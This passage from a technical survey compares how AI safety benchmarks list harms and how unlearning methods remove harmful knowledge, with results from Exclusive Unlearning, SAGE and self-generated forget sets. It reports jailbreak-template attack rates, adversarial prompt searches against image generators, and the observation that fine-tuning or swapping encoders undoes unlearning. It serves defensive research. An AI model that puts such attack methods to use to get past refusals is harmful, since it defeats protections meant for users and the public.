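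| Region and nationality | morality; economy; security |

Religion and disability are missing. The race entries differ only in the group attacked, although the second prompt told the model not to create separate scenarios by substituting one object for another. The gender entries instead divide stereotypes by subject. The crime entries cover only hacking, phishing and financial fraud, and none of the 45 scenarios mentions child sexual exploitation. Asking the model to assess its own coverage did not prevent these omissions.

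Ding and colleagues tested how distinct the five main categories are. They converted the 900 requests written for the list into vectors and compared pairs by cosine similarity. The median similarity within a category ranged from 0.160 for violence to 0.271 for pornography, and between categories it ranged from 0.080 to 0.141. Requests in the same category were somewhat more alike, but for violence the difference was small. The test measures overlap between the main categories, not between the scenarios inside them. It also can't show whether the list omits a harm, because every request was written for the list.

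### Twelve hazards

The industry consortium MLCommons publishes a widely used safety benchmark with a much shorter list. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazards in three groups. Physical hazards include violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and nonphysical hazards include hate, privacy and defamation. The two contextual hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful in some products and acceptable in others, so a developer can leave them out of the test.

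This list avoids some of CatQA's faults by defining behaviour as well as topics. Financial advice breaks the standard if it lacks a disclaimer, so a model can still discuss retirement planning. An answer may give information about violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The hate rule covers sensitive personal characteristics but leaves out profession, political affiliation and criminal history. That settles some disputed cases, though people who define hate differently can still object.

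The hazards are broad enough to cover many unlisted cases. The definition of nonviolent crimes, for instance, gives examples instead of a complete list. Annotators only decide whether a response violates any of the 12 hazards, not which one, so overlap between hazards doesn't affect the verdict. But there is no catch-all category, so a harmful response that fits no definition counts as acceptable, and the benchmark's scores can't show how often this happens. The test prompts follow the same list, with 1,000 per hazard in each of two datasets.

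*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version of the benchmark. Its developers aimed for categories that don't overlap, compared their list with 17 others, and expected to update it frequently. Comparing lists is an easy way to find gaps, since any entry missing from the developers' own list is a candidate for addition, but it can't reveal a harm that every list omits.

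Translating between lists can also lose information. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* merges these 12 hazards into seven categories for its classifier and describes the conversion as "lossy but consistent". A category made from two hazards always expands back into the same two, but the label no longer shows which of them a text belonged to. The classifier also leaves out elections and disinformation because MLCommons had not yet settled that part of its standard.

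### Forty-four classes

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, built a much finer list by combining the categories of ten earlier safety datasets. They first broke up vague entries such as "illegal activities", partly because laws differ between countries. Hate speech, for example, can be a crime in Germany, but the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. GPT-4 then assigned the datasets' requests to the new classes or to "Others". Four of the researchers read everything in "Others", added or divided classes as needed, and repeated the process until all four agreed that the list, by then 44 classes long, needed no more changes.

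This resembles a method Adcock and Collier describe, in which researchers use individual cases to correct an indicator. The share of cases in "Others" also estimates the remainder at each round, as long as GPT-4 doesn't put odd cases in the nearest class instead. But the estimate applies only to the ten datasets, and existing lists often resemble one another. For example, HEx-PHI, a benchmark in Xie and colleagues' survey, has essentially the same 11 categories as CatQA, including political campaigning and tailored financial advice.

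The finer classes showed how unevenly the older datasets covered harm. Together, those datasets contained about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. Requests about crimes against animals and leaks of personal information were also rare. A model that handled self-harm badly could still get a good overall score. Xie and colleagues gave every class ten requests and had to write many of them, because the older datasets didn't contain enough usable examples.

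Separate scores revealed large differences between classes. On average, the 56 language models tested complied with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, but most models readily gave legal advice. A developer who considers legal advice harmless can ignore that class, which would be impossible if the benchmark reported only one score.

Even 44 classes leave some problems unsolved. Pornography appears as an example of a sexual crime, although a separate class covers sexually explicit content. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test requests that involve several kinds of harm at once, and that new risks will require new classes.

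Some lists have a category for leftover cases, such as "General Harm" in HarmBench, another benchmark in the survey. This keeps miscellaneous cases in the test but gives little help to a developer who wants concrete components. Leftover cases can also be numerous, as in ConceptGuard, where the grouping discarded 62% of the tagged examples.

### Estimating the remainder

Reading a list can show that a harm is missing, but not how common it is. To estimate the remainder, a developer needs cases that don't come from the list:

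1. Collect material from real use, such as conversation logs and user reports, and draw a random sample.
2. Have raters decide which cases belong to the harm category. They should use the written definition and not see the components yet, so that the list doesn't influence what counts as harm. Continue until 200 cases belong.
3. Show the components to at least two raters. Working separately, they assign each case to every component it fits, or to none.
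4. Resolve the disagreements and report the share of cases that fit nowhere, along with its uncertainty.

Suppose that 30 of the 200 cases fit nowhere. The estimated remainder is p = 30/200, or 15%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025

A 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 10% to 20%. If removal succeeds in 95% of listed cases and 20% of unlisted cases, as in the earlier example, the overall success rate is between 80% and 87.5%. Halving the interval would take four times as many cases.

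Disagreement between raters can matter just as much. Suppose two raters each mark 30 cases as fitting nowhere, and they agree on 90% of the 200. They disagree on 20 cases, ten marked only by one rater and ten only by the other, and both marked another 20. Depending on how they resolve the disagreements, the remainder could be from 20 to 40 cases, which is again 10% to 20%. The developer should therefore report agreement on the unassigned cases separately.

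The way the developer finds the cases can also bias the result. Harm is rare in ordinary conversations, so a developer may search for it with a classifier. If the classifier finds listed harms twice as often as unlisted ones, the sample contains half as many unlisted cases as it should. A sample with 15 unlisted cases and 85 listed ones should then have had 30 unlisted cases for the same 85, which makes the true remainder 26% rather than 15%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error. Adding a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag would help correct it, although raters might have to read many of them to find a few harmful ones.

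The same raters can assign a sample of harmless cases to the components to find entries that don't belong. If many requests for ordinary financial help fall under "retirement planning", that component needs a narrower definition. Cases that fit several components show where the list overlaps. Raters should also mark unassigned cases whose harm comes only from a combination of elements.

The developer can use the unassigned cases to decide which components to add. If 12 of the 30 concern disability, a new component for disability lowers the remainder in the sample to 18 cases, or 9%. This figure probably underestimates the true remainder, because the developer chose the new component to fit those cases. A fresh sample gives a fairer estimate. Even if all 200 cases in the new sample fit a component, the true remainder could be as high as about 1.5%.

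## Removing without a list of harms

Any list of harms may be incomplete, so some researchers try to do without one. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) has the developer list what a model should keep, then makes the model forget everything else. Two other methods start from a concept's name and use the model to find the rest of the concept. All three remove things that nobody listed, but they can also cause a lot of side damage, and researchers usually use another list to limit it.

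### Naming what to keep

Exclusive Unlearning does turn the task round. The developer supplies 40,000 examples of the wanted behaviour and no harmful text. The text to forget comes from the model. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model makes up a request of 64 tokens and then an answer of 128. Sasaki and colleagues sampled 40,000 of these. Training minimises

loss = λ × (average of log p(x)) − (1 − λ) × (average of log p(y))

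Here x is text the model has just written, y is text from the kept examples, and p is the probability the model gives to a text. Most of the experiments used λ = 0.6.

The first term pushes the model to give every possible next word the same probability. Suppose the vocabulary had four words and the model gave one a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The average log probability, weighted by those probabilities, would be −0.17. With 0.25 for every word it would be −1.39, the lowest possible value. The second term is ordinary training on the kept examples. Outside the kept subject, the trained model mostly produces gibberish, which a separate check detects and replaces with a fixed refusal.

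Sasaki and colleagues kept medicine in one set of experiments and mathematics in another, using four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They compared the results with four methods that did learn from harmful data:

- Plain unlearning lowers the probability of 40,000 harmful examples.
- Eraser does the same after adding random text before and after each harmful prompt.
- SKU trains a copy on the same 40,000 examples and subtracts its task vector, much like the negation in SPUNGE.
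- DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from 40,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

All four also trained on the kept examples. The main test put each of 100 harmful questions into 20 jailbreak templates, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the share of these 2,000 attacks that succeeded when the kept subject was medicine.

| Method | Llama 1B, % | Llama 3B, % | OLMo 1B, % | OLMo 7B, % |
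|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Medical training only | 48.6 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Plain unlearning | 21.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| Eraser | 17.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 45.1 |
| SKU | 11.9 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The models also kept their medical ability. On four multiple-choice tests, their average scores were at most 2.2 percentage points lower than those of copies given only medical training.

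Plain unlearning stopped every harmful question in the test when no jailbreak template was used. Its 40,000 examples apparently covered the subjects well enough, and the attacks succeeded because of their wording. The comparison is therefore better evidence about disguised requests than about unlisted kinds of harm. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak template moves a harmful request towards ordinary requests in the model's hidden states, where plain unlearning has little effect. Exclusive Unlearning makes the model forget most ordinary requests too, so the template no longer helps.

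When the kept subject was mathematics, the baselines sometimes did equally well. For instance, plain unlearning let through no attacks on the smaller OLMo model, but 42.0% of attacks on the larger one. SKU let through between 3.6% and 8.5%.

This version of SKU may have been at a disadvantage because the copy trained on the kept examples along with the harmful ones, so subtracting its task vector should also remove some of what it learned about medicine. SKU did have the lowest medical summarisation score of all the trained models. But when mathematics was the kept subject, its school mathematics scores rose above the original models', which doesn't fit this explanation.

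### When the kept list is incomplete

After Sasaki and colleagues kept only medicine in the larger OLMo model, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, slightly below guessing. A medical assistant may well need arithmetic, for example to work out a dose from a child's weight. If the kept examples include too little arithmetic, the model may lose that ability too.

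The edited models kept some abilities that were not on the list. They still responded to questions about photosynthesis and poor sleep, which Sasaki and colleagues explain by the topics' closeness to medicine. That explanation works less well for two other requests the models still responded to, one for an apology to a customer and one to play a character after an apocalypse.

Harmful knowledge within the kept subject is a more serious gap. A model that keeps medical knowledge also keeps the dual-use parts, such as which drugs are dangerous together. The harmful questions in the tests were general, and Sasaki and colleagues report no separate score for medical ones.

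Coverage also matters for forgetting, although nobody writes a list of harms. The random text has to be varied enough to reach most of what the model can do. When the made-up requests were only 16 tokens long instead of 64, the smaller Llama model's attack rate rose from 0.0% to 33.0%. When the sampling favored likely words more strongly, 17% of the undisguised harmful questions succeeded.

The forgetting is also easy to undo. Further training on 400 ordinary instruction examples from the Alpaca collection raised the attack rate to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will train again.

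### An image generator that searches for what is left

A keyword list for an image generator covers only the wordings that somebody thought of. *SAGE* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which shares nothing but its name with the method for repairing unlearning updates, starts from one word and searches for other ways to evoke the concept. It trains Stable Diffusion's text encoder in a cycle:

1. Warm up. For the first 200 of 1,000 steps, erase the plain word, such as "nudity".
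2. Search. Put the word into a short template. Leave the word alone and adjust the vectors of the template's other words in 30 small steps, until the edited encoder again reads the prompt as the concept.
3. Erase. Train the encoder to steer pictures for the adjusted prompt away from the concept.
4. Repeat the search and the erasure until training ends.

Two similarity scores guide the search. H₁ compares the edited encoder's vector for the adjusted prompt with the original encoder's vector for the plain prompt. It is high if the edited model still treats the adjusted prompt as the concept. H₂ compares the original encoder's vectors for the two prompts, and it is low if the adjusted prompt has moved far from the plain one. The search minimises

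−H₁ + H₂/H₁

When H₁ is 0.8, lowering H₂ from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the result from 0.2 to −0.3. The search therefore favours prompts that are far from the plain wording but still evoke the concept. No person or image detector checks these prompts. The limits of the concept depend on the encoder's similarity scores, and the adjusted prompts are vectors that nobody can read as a list.

On I2P, the collection of real users' prompts, a detector found 303 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 6 after SAGE. AdvUnlearn, which also trains against attack prompts, left 4. Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against SAGE and 6.3% against AdvUnlearn. Two attacks that use the model's internals each succeeded 5.6% of the time against AdvUnlearn, compared with 9.2% and 9.9% against SAGE.

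The SAGE paper gives examples rather than a separate score for prompts that never name nudity. One is for a goddess with "clothes barely covering roundings". Another is for a study of a woman in a forest and ends with a painter's name. SAGE avoided nudity in both cases, while several other methods didn't.

In a wider test on I2P's seven categories of prompt, the share of pictures that a classifier marked as inappropriate fell from 30.3% to 2.6% overall, and from 31.2% to 1.7% for the hate prompts. The drop for hate is striking because that category has few definite visual signs, but the classifier detects inappropriate pictures in general, not hateful ones specifically. The paper doesn't report which words the researchers erased for this test or how much side damage resulted.

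In the nudity experiments, protecting a list of everyday objects prevented severe damage to ordinary pictures. SAGE keeps the text vectors of 243 such objects in the same relation to one another, and further constrains those that have drifted most. Without either protection, the search and erasure removed every exposed body part, but FID (lower is better) rose from 16.6 to 73.4, whereas it rose only to 19.2 with the full method. The score for how well pictures matched their captions also fell by half without protection.

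SAGE edits the encoder and leaves the part of the generator that produces the image unchanged. A developer can therefore move the edited encoder into related models, and in three such cases it removed 86% to 97% of detected nudity. For the same reason, anyone with the weights can put the original encoder back.

### A model that writes its own forget set

Yamashita and colleagues have a language model generate the facts about a target that it should unlearn. It produces each fact as a three-part triplet, such as "Harry Potter", "defeat" and "Voldemort". The original model checks the triplets, and the accepted ones are turned into sentences for the forget set, the text to be unlearned. The model being edited generates new triplets in every round, so the forget set reflects the facts it can still produce. The original model also generates ordinary descriptions of the target, and training alternates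 between the two kinds of text.

Yamashita and colleagues removed 30 real people from a model, one at a time. They tested whether the model could still name the person from a description and whether it could supply facts about them. The table counts only questions that the original model answered correctly, so every score started at 100%.

| Model and forget set | Target: name / facts, % | Other people: name / facts, % |
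|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Wikipedia article | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.3 / 12.4 |
| Mistral, self-written text | 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.8 / 84.0 |
| Llama, Wikipedia article | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.6 / 20.6 |
| Llama, self-written text | 0.0 / 0.0 | 49.3 / 70.3 |

The researchers stopped each run at the first check where both target scores had reached zero, so the damage at that point is more informative than the zeros themselves. Self-written text preserved far more knowledge of other people, though Llama still lost half its ability to name them.

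The models also forgot the facts about the target that they had not written down. Mistral's triplets covered only 38% of the facts it could supply about the target, and Llama's covered 43%. Giving the models a list of relation types, such as place of birth, raised coverage to 88% and 87%. The fuller lists made no difference to forgetting on this test, but the models retained more knowledge about other people, with Llama's score for facts rising from 70.3% to 85.7%.

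Hate has no attributes like a person's name, birthplace and occupation. Many harms take the form of procedural knowledge (such as how to make a bomb), implicit knowledge, or knowledge distributed across a model, all of which Yamashita and colleagues leave to future work.

### From people to dangerous subjects

Two other teams have tried using machine-written forget sets to remove dangerous knowledge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, gave GPT-4o-mini only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". The model divided the subject into ten parts, wrote 20 points on each part for each of four levels of reader, and turned the points into textbook chapters. The forget set was the 20,000 longest sentences from these chapters.

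So this method still splits the category, but a language model does the splitting. The division into ten parts made the text more varied, but it didn't consistently improve unlearning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues scored each version by giving equal weight to forgetting and to retained ability. On biosecurity, the full procedure scored 17.8, and removing the points and the reader levels lowered the score to 12.7. Removing the division as well raised it to 14.2. On cybersecurity, this last removal lowered the score from 17.8 to 16.9.

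The forget set that experts made for WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, did better on biosecurity than the textbook set in five of six combinations of model and method. In one combination, Llama-3's score fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the expert set and to 49.2% with the textbook set.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, had the target model write the forget set itself, with some of the text written in response to jailbreak prompts meant to bring out knowledge that plain questions miss. For all three unlearning methods tested on Llama-3, using this set removed more biosecurity knowledge than using the expert set, but less cybersecurity knowledge. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, so its text represented the subject less well. A model may be able to choose the right answer in a test without being able to write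 a good account of the field.

Even a precise forget set doesn't determine what else a model forgets. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tried to stop six models from reciting chosen songs and books. When the forget set was text found by a keyword search of a training corpus, the models could recite on average 21.4% fewer passages from the chosen works and 23.4% fewer from works they were supposed to keep. When the researchers used the exact test passages as the forget set, the models recited almost none of the chosen passages, but they could no longer recite many others either.

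### Comparing the alternatives with a hand-made list

| Approach | Who or what draws the boundary | What it can miss | What it can damage | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made list of harms | The people who write the list | Unlisted harms and disguised requests | Harmless uses of the listed parts | Products whose rules name definite things |
| Exclusive Unlearning | The people who choose the kept examples | Harm within the kept subject | Wanted abilities outside it | Services with a single purpose |
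| SAGE | The text encoder, starting from one word | Harm that the encoder places far from the word | Concepts that the keep list doesn't protect | Image services that don't release their weights |
| Self-written triplets | The model, starting from a name | Methods, skills and implicit knowledge | Knowledge of similar people | General assistants that receive deletion requests |

A gap in a list of examples to keep is easier to notice than a gap in a list of harms. Suppose the kept examples cover 90% of legitimate requests, and the edited model handles 98% of those and 30% of the rest. It then handles 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 91.2% of legitimate requests. People who make the other 8.8% get a refusal or a bad answer, and some of them will complain, but someone who finds an unlisted harm has a reason to keep quiet about it.

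A hospital could accept such failures in a service that only answers medical questions, and add kept examples as complaints come in. This approach wouldn't work for a general assistant, because nobody can list everything its users might legitimately want. Its developer could instead use a classifier that reads a policy.

The hospital would still need a list of harms, but a much shorter one. If most non-medical knowledge has been removed from the model, the list only has to cover the misuse of medicine, such as poisoning, and medical experts could check it for gaps. Sasaki and colleagues did not test this combination.
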